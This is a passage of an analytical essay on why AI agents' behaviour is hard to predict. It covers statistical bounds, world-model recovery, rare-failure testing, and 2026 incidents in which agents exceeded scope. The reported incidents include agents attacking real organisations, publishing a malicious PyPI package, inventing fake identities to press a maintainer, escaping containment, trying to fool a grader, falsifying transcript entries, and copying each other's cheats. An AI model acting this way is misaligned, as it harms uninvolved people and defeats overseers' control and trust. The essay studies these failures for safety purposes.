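For a simple case like this, the paper's condition reduces to a short inequality. Let q be the share of past cases that already met the new condition. Let a and b be the shares of all cases that met it and turned out well under A and B. The overseer can rule out A only if

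b − a > 1 − q

The overseer can be sure that the AI will not choose A if and only if B's advantage in the familiar cases is larger than the share of unfamiliar cases. In the example, the advantage is 0.2 and the unfamiliar share is 0.6, so the overseer cannot be sure. If 90% of patients had already been at the target level, with b at 0.8 and a at 0.4, the advantage of 0.4 would exceed the unfamiliar share of 0.1, and the overseer could rule out A. If neither treatment passes this test against the other, one world model that fits the record favours A and another favours B.

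The bounds get wider as the overseer knows less about the change. If the AI moves to an older population, and the overseer knows only that 90% of those patients are at the target level, B might seem anywhere from 55 points worse than A to 100 points better. If the overseer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, no record of behaviour, however long, rules out any decision.

Relaxing the other assumptions also widens the bounds. If the AI's beliefs about the probabilities are off by up to 10 percentage points in total, B in the original case could seem up to 55 points worse or 88 points better. If the AI is pursuing a stand-in for recovery, and the overseer knows nothing about how the two are related, the record again rules out nothing. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the bounds, as does reliable knowledge of what causes what.

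The bounds are this wide partly because they allow for every world model that fits the record, including ones that a doctor would find ridiculous. A doctor can make a much sharper prediction by assuming that the AI's model of blood pressure is roughly the same as doctors' own, but that prediction then depends on the assumption as well as the record. Similarly, a year of correct bookkeeping is good evidence about how the invoice agent will handle next month's invoices, but much weaker evidence about what it will do once somebody connects it to a payment account.

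### Recovering the agent's world model

The overseer in the medical example could not tell which world model the AI had. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an overseer can sometimes recover a world model from an agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent accepts goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence. On each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

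The method is to offer the agent choices between goals. Suppose a machine jams 30% of the time when a robot starts it, and the overseer wants to know whether the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, contains this information. The overseer gives the robot a goal that it can meet by starting the machine 100 times with either at most k jams or more than k, and the robot's first action commits it to one of these options. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching near k = 30. The overseer can use the switching point to estimate how often the machine jams.

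If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 7 percentage points. Making the goals 100 times as long reduces it to about 0.7 points. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more about its environment, and an overseer can recover more of that knowledge from the agent.

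The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the same agent with n = 101 could be wrong by nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the true probability. It could satisfy the theorem without having learned that the event can happen. There is no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that achieves every one-step goal as well as possible whatever the probabilities are, so no one can infer them from its choices.

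The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

The original theorem did not cover agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to such agents and to environments that they cannot fully see. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent could get half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between the two options, and an overseer could then learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also notes that, oddly, the result holds even for an agent that cannot tell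 any of the states apart, because the overseer defines the goals by the true states and the agent can reach them by wandering at random. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for slowness.

These theorems don't contradict the medical example, because an overseer who can set an agent any goal and see how it begins can learn far more than one who can only watch. Even so, a model recovered this way would not settle the medical case. It would give the probability of each combination of blood pressure and recovery after each treatment, but the two rival models already agree on those probabilities. They disagree about whether changing blood pressure would change recovery. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can perform well on every goal in one environment without knowing which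 of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. The method would help if changing blood pressure were one of the AI's own actions.

A recovered world model also doesn't reveal the agent's own goals, since the overseer supplies the goals during the questioning. Richens and colleagues caution that the agent's policy may contain the model even if the agent doesn't use it to plan. To apply the method to an office agent, an overseer would have to describe the office as a finite set of states with fixed probabilities, then find an agent that was competent at long sequences of goals there. Richens and colleagues leave larger-scale algorithms to future research.

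### How much a clean test proves

Testing requires no theory of how the agent works. Let p be the chance that a run goes wrong. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, an overseer can reject any value of p that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n runs would reveal a failure at least 95% of the time.

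Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is one run in 23,501. If each run carried this risk independently, the chance that a 1,000-run test would miss the problem is

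(1 − 1/23,501)^1,000 ≈ 0.96

The overseer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Six failures are also too few to measure the rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000.

The runs were probably far from independent. Four of the six bad runs involved the same model, evaluation and target, and all six took place in environments that came from one outside partner and had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Whatever made one run of that evaluation go wrong also made the others more likely to. Runs in properly sealed environments could not have failed this way, however many times the testers repeated them.

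A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If a test has n runs divided into groups of m similar runs, and the correlation between runs in the same group is r, then the test is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. Suppose an overseer tests an agent 100 times in each of ten scenarios, and r is 0.5. The 1,000 runs are then worth about 20, and if all are clean the rule of three gives a limit of about 15%, instead of 0.3%. The overseer would learn more from 1,000 different scenarios with one run each.

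The rate also depends on which runs you count. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its first search had missed some transcripts, and that a further incident had brought the number of bad runs to seven. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that figure is little help in estimating the risk in a cybersecurity test with an open internet connection.

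### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Counting failures discards information, because a run that almost failed counts the same as one that was never close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this difference to predict failures that had not yet appeared. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request may produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. For a specific answer, researchers can often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when it is far too small to measure by repeating the request.

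Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the most dangerous requests in a small sample. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. A tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. The method assumes that this pattern continues, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest values in each sample. They justified the method with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods.

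They tried the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and in 72% of cases across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of its forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

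Jones and colleagues also gave a model thousands of job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

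Requests that each look safe can add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. A developer who looked only for especially dangerous requests would miss this risk.

The method would be harder to apply to agents. The invoice agent's forty steps depend on what its tools return, so nobody can calculate the chance of a bad run from the model's word probabilities alone, and repeating the whole run thousands of times would be expensive. Jones and colleagues also never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in scale, and they drew the small sample and the large one from the same source. Their method can therefore predict what happens when people make the same kinds of request more often, but not when they start making new kinds.

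Testers can also build situations likely to provoke a failure. After the incidents, Anthropic put its models in a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. This is about 19,000 times the rate of one in 23,501 in the original review, although the two figures cover different mixtures of models and slightly different kinds of harm. Anthropic warns that a fixed test would probably give a figure lower than 82%, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. It also says it does not know how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

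A deliberate search can find failures that random testing would almost never reach, but someone first has to think of the situation to test. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether its environment was real and could not be solved within its scope.

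## How agents with hard goals find routes nobody expected

An agent is especially likely to surprise its overseer when the intended route to its goal doesn't work. It keeps searching, and it may try routes that the overseer never considered and so never ruled out. For example, in the summer of 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI were testing attacked real organisations while trying to finish difficult exercises.

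### When the intended route fails

Suppose the invoice agent's bank statement is missing a page. The last few payments are not in the data, so the books won't balance however carefully the agent matches the rest. The office manager would want the agent to report the gap and stop. But the agent could also write to the bank for the page, or log in to a customer's payment portal with a password from an old email. The manager forbade neither, having assumed that the page would be there. Both would be out-of-scope actions, meaning actions outside what the overseer meant the agent to do, whether or not anyone forbade them.

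Hard tasks bring out such actions even if the agent's tendencies stay the same. Let i be the chance that the intended route works, and let o be the chance that an agent whose intended route has failed goes on to succeed by an out-of-scope one. Out-of-scope routes then account for this share of its successes:

(1 − i)o / (i + (1 − i)o)

Suppose that whenever an agent fails to find the intended solution to a task, it has a 5% chance of finding one that is out of scope. On easy tasks, where it finds the intended solution 90% of the time, under 1% of its successes are out of scope. On hard tasks, where it finds the intended solution 10% of the time, the share is 31%. If a task has no intended solution, the share is 100%. An overseer who has tested an agent only on easy tasks may therefore conclude that it stays in scope, when it has rarely needed to look for another solution.

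In practice o is not fixed, because an agent that keeps going has more chances to try something out of scope. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being out of scope, the chance of at least one such attempt is about 10% after ten attempts and about 95% after 300.

Scoring often favours continuing over stopping. If a test awards a point for the answer and nothing for accurately reporting that the task is broken, trying a route with one chance in a thousand of working has a higher expected score than stopping. Developers also train agents on scored tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including behaviour nobody wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from about a decade ago in which an AI player kept hitting the same targets for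 points instead of finishing the race. It also describes a recent case in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has measured how often models cheat. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, AISI gave models cybersecurity exercises with stated limits and had another model search the records for actions that broke those limits. All five models tried to cheat some of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates are probably higher, since the searching model may have missed some attempts. In some cases a model wrote out reasoning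 about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks that how developers train a model matters a good deal.

A setup error made one of the exercises impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

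### The AI Security Institute's incident

Four days after that study appeared, AISI's agents began doing something more serious, taking out-of-scope actions on the live internet that were directed at real people and organisations. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into to find a hidden piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

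The 21% and 3% rates are rough because the runs affected each other. Some agents left behind accounts and public messages that agents in later runs found and used. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Sol acted through an account it had taken over from a Mythos 5 agent. Sol might not have taken its two actions if AISI had tested it alone.

The most serious run lasted more than 34 hours. The agent could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched the internet for names from the exercise. It found a real open-source project whose name contained one of them, and a second developer whose public email address contained another. Both were unrelated to the exercise, but the agent treated them as part of it. It offered the project a bug fix that contained malicious code, and created fake people to vouch for the fix and press the maintainer to accept it. Sinan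 Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then rewrote its earlier posts to look harmless and used a fake identity to dispute the warning. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

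Faulty prompts explain part of this. In several runs, the prompt mistakenly marked the intended way in as off limits, which left the agent with no permitted route. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

AISI had left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The prompt specified which networks the agent could attack, but it did not restrict the agent's internet use or tell it not to deceive people. AISI explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend. It admitted that the agents acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

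Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the incident the day after AISI disclosed it, was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets, since AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Both are right that this general kind of trouble was foreseeable, as AISI's own study had just suggested. It would have been much harder to predict that an agent would pick out two uninvolved developers because of a coincidence in names and then invent colleagues to fool one of them. But AISI did not need to predict those details, because expecting some sort of attack on the outside world would have been reason enough to restrict the connection.

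Nobody knows whether the agent realized it was dealing with real people, and AISI calls the evidence so far mixed. An agent's own statements do not settle this question. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Ten runs on one kind of exercise, with the filters off, also cannot show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use.

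### Notes between OpenAI's agents

In AISI's test, agents that were supposed to work separately came across things other agents had left behind. At OpenAI, agents began leaving things for each other on purpose.

On 8 May 2026, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several online files, but it had no internet access. It kept looking for a way to reach the files, and in one failed attempt it left a file of its own on a shared server that supplied software to many agents. On 12 May another agent needed a protein data file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the server asking for it, although it wrote in its reasoning that this was unlikely to work. By the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own.

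OpenAI had not given these agents any means of communicating. The shared server, like AISI's internet connection, had a different purpose. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from other training, in which agents had tools for working together. In early July, the company rebuilt the server after heavy agent activity had crashed it, which erased the notes but not whatever the agents had learned. The unreleased research model that would soon cause most of the trouble had been in training while the notes were there.

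On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, launching tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters, called the flag. A day later an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas, and its request led to a new message board. Containment then failed, and agents reached the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

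The agents' discussions on the board were clearly linked to impossible tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever found the right answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Many of the tasks probably had no legitimate solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. If the same share applies to all the tasks, roughly 270 to 360 of them cannot be solved as intended, well over 198. Models had presumably already been getting right answers to some of these by unintended means.

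#### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which they could have submitted for full marks. But some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read the record of each run to make sure the agent had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the grader did not do this. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool the nonexistent check, which did not raise their scores. Wijk and colleagues think they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the check worked.

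An overseer who knew the real scoring rule might have predicted that agents with the right answer would submit it and stop. To predict what they actually did, the overseer would have needed to know how they had misunderstood the rule. The overseer in the medical example was in a similar position, knowing what the AI was trying to achieve but not which world model it had. Here the agents' world model was wrong, which made their behaviour harder to predict without making them any more capable.

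#### What the agents did together

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would be useful to the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time.

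OpenAI had meant these runs to be separate attempts, and a risk estimate that assumes they are separate is badly wrong once they are connected. Small risks add up across agents as they do across requests. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so is 86%, and the others would then only have to find it.

The board also weakened individual agents' restraint. One agent paused after noting that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the other had no authority to give it. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was out of scope. Some refused. One wrote that the activity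 was clearly unethical and left, and a few acted to stop others from transferring private data. The agents were also not especially well organised, and they sometimes blocked each other's work.

Outsiders know a lot about this incident, but the evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They also caught Sol making errors in this work. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries that the investigators noticed were obvious small tests, but subtler ones would have been easier to miss.

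The agents were also running without the protections that OpenAI's customers get. When the company later tested models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The July figures are therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves. The reduction is less reassuring for very large deployments, because one per cent of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the board.

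### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

Neither incident shows how much the agents influenced each other, because agents with similar training and equally hopeless tasks might have misbehaved anyway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated these causes in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests. One test was faulty and accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Most of the experiments used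 a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether each piece was accepted. In the first round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid found that the extra cheating came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said the system would accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but not the sentence. The sentence was true and didn't give permission to break the rules, but it may have changed what the agents took their goal to be.

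Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison could mislead, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. In later experiments Vaid planted the record, so that agents faced the same problems and only the record differed. The effect remained:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
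|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions that another team found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models resist cheating seems to depend on the setting.

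An accepted cheat might spread because it shows agents a working method or because it signals permission. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. The sentence about acceptance alone produced a larger rise, which suggests that permission mattered more, at least for Luna. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

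But 68% is still most of the agents, so the method must have some effect. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Agents could still see cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of those who saw one cheated too. An overseer who catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may still teach them how to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheats would help.

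Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When nobody had accepted the cheat, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, and the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Cheating spread on only the first of the two programming problems used in the networks, which limits how general the result is. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

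Agents carried the habit over to new work only within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

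Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are still a problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time, because the same model, under the same rule against cheating, went from rarely breaking the rule to nearly always breaking it after what it could read changed. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes more broadly that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups of them.

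### How much of the surprise came from superior planning

Vaid's agents needed hardly any planning. Making a program return the expected answer for one input is a trick any beginner could think of, and the overseer had foreseen it and explicitly forbidden it in the instructions. But nobody could have worked out from tests of lone agents how often agents would use the trick when other agents were present.

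Superior planning also explains little of the AISI incident. Attackers have used fake identities and booby-trapped software for years, and security workers know to look for both. The agent chose its target badly, and a student saw through the attempt. Persistence explains more, since a person would probably have given up on such a weak lead long before the 34th hour. So does the assumption that an open internet connection was an acceptable risk. That assumption was out of date because models had improved, so the agent's skill did matter, but in comparison with earlier models rather than with people. An agent can surprise its overseers without being better than them at anything, if agents have improved since the overseers last checked.

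The OpenAI incident is the strongest case for superior skill. The agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had tested, through weaknesses that were unknown until they found them. Even staff who knew exactly what the agents were after could not have named those weaknesses in advance, much as a novice playing Stockfish knows it is trying to win but cannot predict its moves. Much of the rest of the incident needed no such skill. The note that started it in May was a request for a missing file, and the July campaign was based on a misreading of how the grader worked. Some of what looks like skill was also due to scale, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and given some of them budgets large enough to run for days.

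Experts who spoke to Scientific American disagree about what the incidents have in common. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that agents reached the outside world differently in each case: OpenAI's found a way out, AISI's had internet access on purpose, and others at Anthropic and Meta had it by accident. Martin sees the common failure as a lack of monitoring during the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers took unauthorised routes whenever these looked useful, even though the developers stand to lose billions if they cannot stop this behaviour.

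These views are compatible, because Martin is explaining why the attempts got as far as they did, and Hobbhahn why the agents made them. AISI's study of cheating is evidence against the idea that greater skill makes agents more likely to make such attempts, since more capable models did not try to cheat more often. Capability does change how the attempts turn out. OpenAI reports that most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that reward hacks have grown more complex as its models have improved. A weaker agent with the same impossible task might have looked for the same way around it and failed to find it, and its overseers would have had less reason to notice that it had looked.

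## How tools and connections spread the effects of one action

The damage from an unexpected action depends heavily on the tool the agent used. If the invoice agent can only read, misreading a bill leads at worst to a wrong report. If it also controls a payment account, the same mistake costs somebody money. Zhu and Cai use the term "environmental coupling" for how directly an agent's actions affect the world. Coupling has little to do with the agent's intelligence, since people can give a weak model broad permissions.

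### Six kinds of connection

Reading data doesn't change it, but it can harm people whose private information the agent collects. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model downloaded the email addresses of every user of a real company's app within about 20 actions. The company can ask for the copy to be deleted, but the addresses have already left its control. Strangers can also influence an agent through what it reads, because text on a web page can change what the agent does with its other tools.

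An agent that changes a record affects everyone who relies on it. The change is instant, but people may not notice it until they next use the record. An office manager can restore a cancelled invoice from a backup, but that doesn't correct a tax return the accountant filed in the meantime.

A file that an agent publishes can reach people and machines the agent doesn't know about, sometimes within minutes. Taking the file down prevents new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies.

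A payment affects the payer, the recipient and anyone else who needed the money. Some payments go through in seconds. Card companies can often reverse a disputed charge, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final unless the recipient sends the money back.

Messages to people arrive almost at once, but the replies may take days and are much harder to predict. The sender can apologise for a message, but the recipient will still have read it. This applies to "I don't think your warning is fair", which Claude Mythos 5 told the maintainer in the AI Security Institute's test, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

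When an agent delegates work to other agents, its action can have effects through all of their tools. If each agent passes work to three others, four rounds of delegation add 120 agents to the first, and stopping the first does not stop the rest. To undo the results, someone has to find out what each agent did. Zhu and Cai point out that shared protocols let agents exchange tasks without establishing that the recipient is trustworthy, and that groups of agents can all fail in the same way.

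### The package that left the exercise

One incident that Anthropic reported in July 2026 involved several of these connections. In an exercise that Irregular, Anthropic's outside partner, had built, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for hidden data in a fictional firm's simulated network. It was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

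The model reached the real internet on about its 30th action. By its 70th, it had chosen to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. The plan was for a machine belonging to the fictional firm to install the package.

The model used most of its next 1,300 actions to open a PyPI account. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency, but failed at both. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted and published the package.

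Fifteen real systems ran the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database.

| Moment | Anthropic and Irregular | Claude Mythos 5 | The security company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run begins | Thought the exercise was sealed off | Had instructions saying it had no internet access | Had nothing to do with the exercise |
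| The model reaches the internet | Did not know | Described the internet as simulated | Did not know |
| The model publishes the package | Did not know | Expected a machine in the exercise to install it | Did not know |
| Fifteen systems run the package | Did not know | Took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise | Had a scanner that ran the package, but did not notice the leak |
| The model enters the database | Did not know | Still described its surroundings as simulated | Did not detect the intrusion |
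| Anthropic reviews old runs on 23 and 24 July | Found the incident | Had finished its run | Heard from Anthropic on 27 July at the earliest |

Neither the overseers nor the model foresaw what happened to the security company. Anthropic says that when the model uploaded the package, it did not know the company existed. To predict the break-in, someone would have needed to know that the connection was open, that scanners would install the package, and that one of those scanners would leak its credentials, which the company itself apparently did not know.

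The general kind of harm was much easier to foresee. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay" if this was the real internet. It then dismissed that concern because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections and took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

PyPI's automatic defences reacted much faster than any of the overseers. Using the registry's public log, Hakan (2026) reported in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that the package dated from 18 July and that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic gives the time as less than an hour. PyPI acted about five days before Anthropic began its review. Hakan also notes that a popular package with a similar name had about 778,000 downloads that day. If 1% of them had gone to the harmful package instead,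 it would have reached about 7,800 systems. The 1% is only a guess, but the model's action would have been the same whether or not those downloads had happened.

### What the models did with signs that their targets were real

The models in the other two incidents responded differently to the evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs it failed to find the hidden data in the simulated target, came across the real company's website and attacked it instead. It wrote that the site was real but carried on because it assumed the site was part of the exercise. When Anthropic later replayed parts of one run and questioned the model, in 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation. When asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation for a real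 company's systems.

Opus 4.7 therefore correctly identified what it was attacking but misjudged what it was allowed to do. In reruns, the model went on to interact with the site about two-thirds of the time, and more evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site.

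The third model was an unreleased research model. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it on the internet. It tested whether this internet was real, concluded that it was inside a sealed copy, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised the company's name, declared it off limits and stopped.

In July Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, since the research model was the newest of the three, but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases. That caution was justified, because when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run may have been lucky.

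Mythos 5 was the worst at interpreting the signs that the systems were real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without the history, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly wrote that a system was real after only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but rarely did while pursuing a plan that depended on the internet being fake.

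As the run went on, the model also became less likely to say that its actions might affect anything real. When Anthropic paused the record shortly after the model had committed to its plan and asked about this, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. An overseer who asked the model about possible harm would have got the most useful answer long before the harm occurred.

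Anthropic suggests that the bias may arise because many training tasks take place in simulations, which could teach a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In one such task, Mythos 5 decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. It was right about the sandbox, but the same purchase in the real world would be theft.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

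In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, so the models took real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". On this view, the models did what Anthropic had asked but were mistaken about their environment.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two problems with the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

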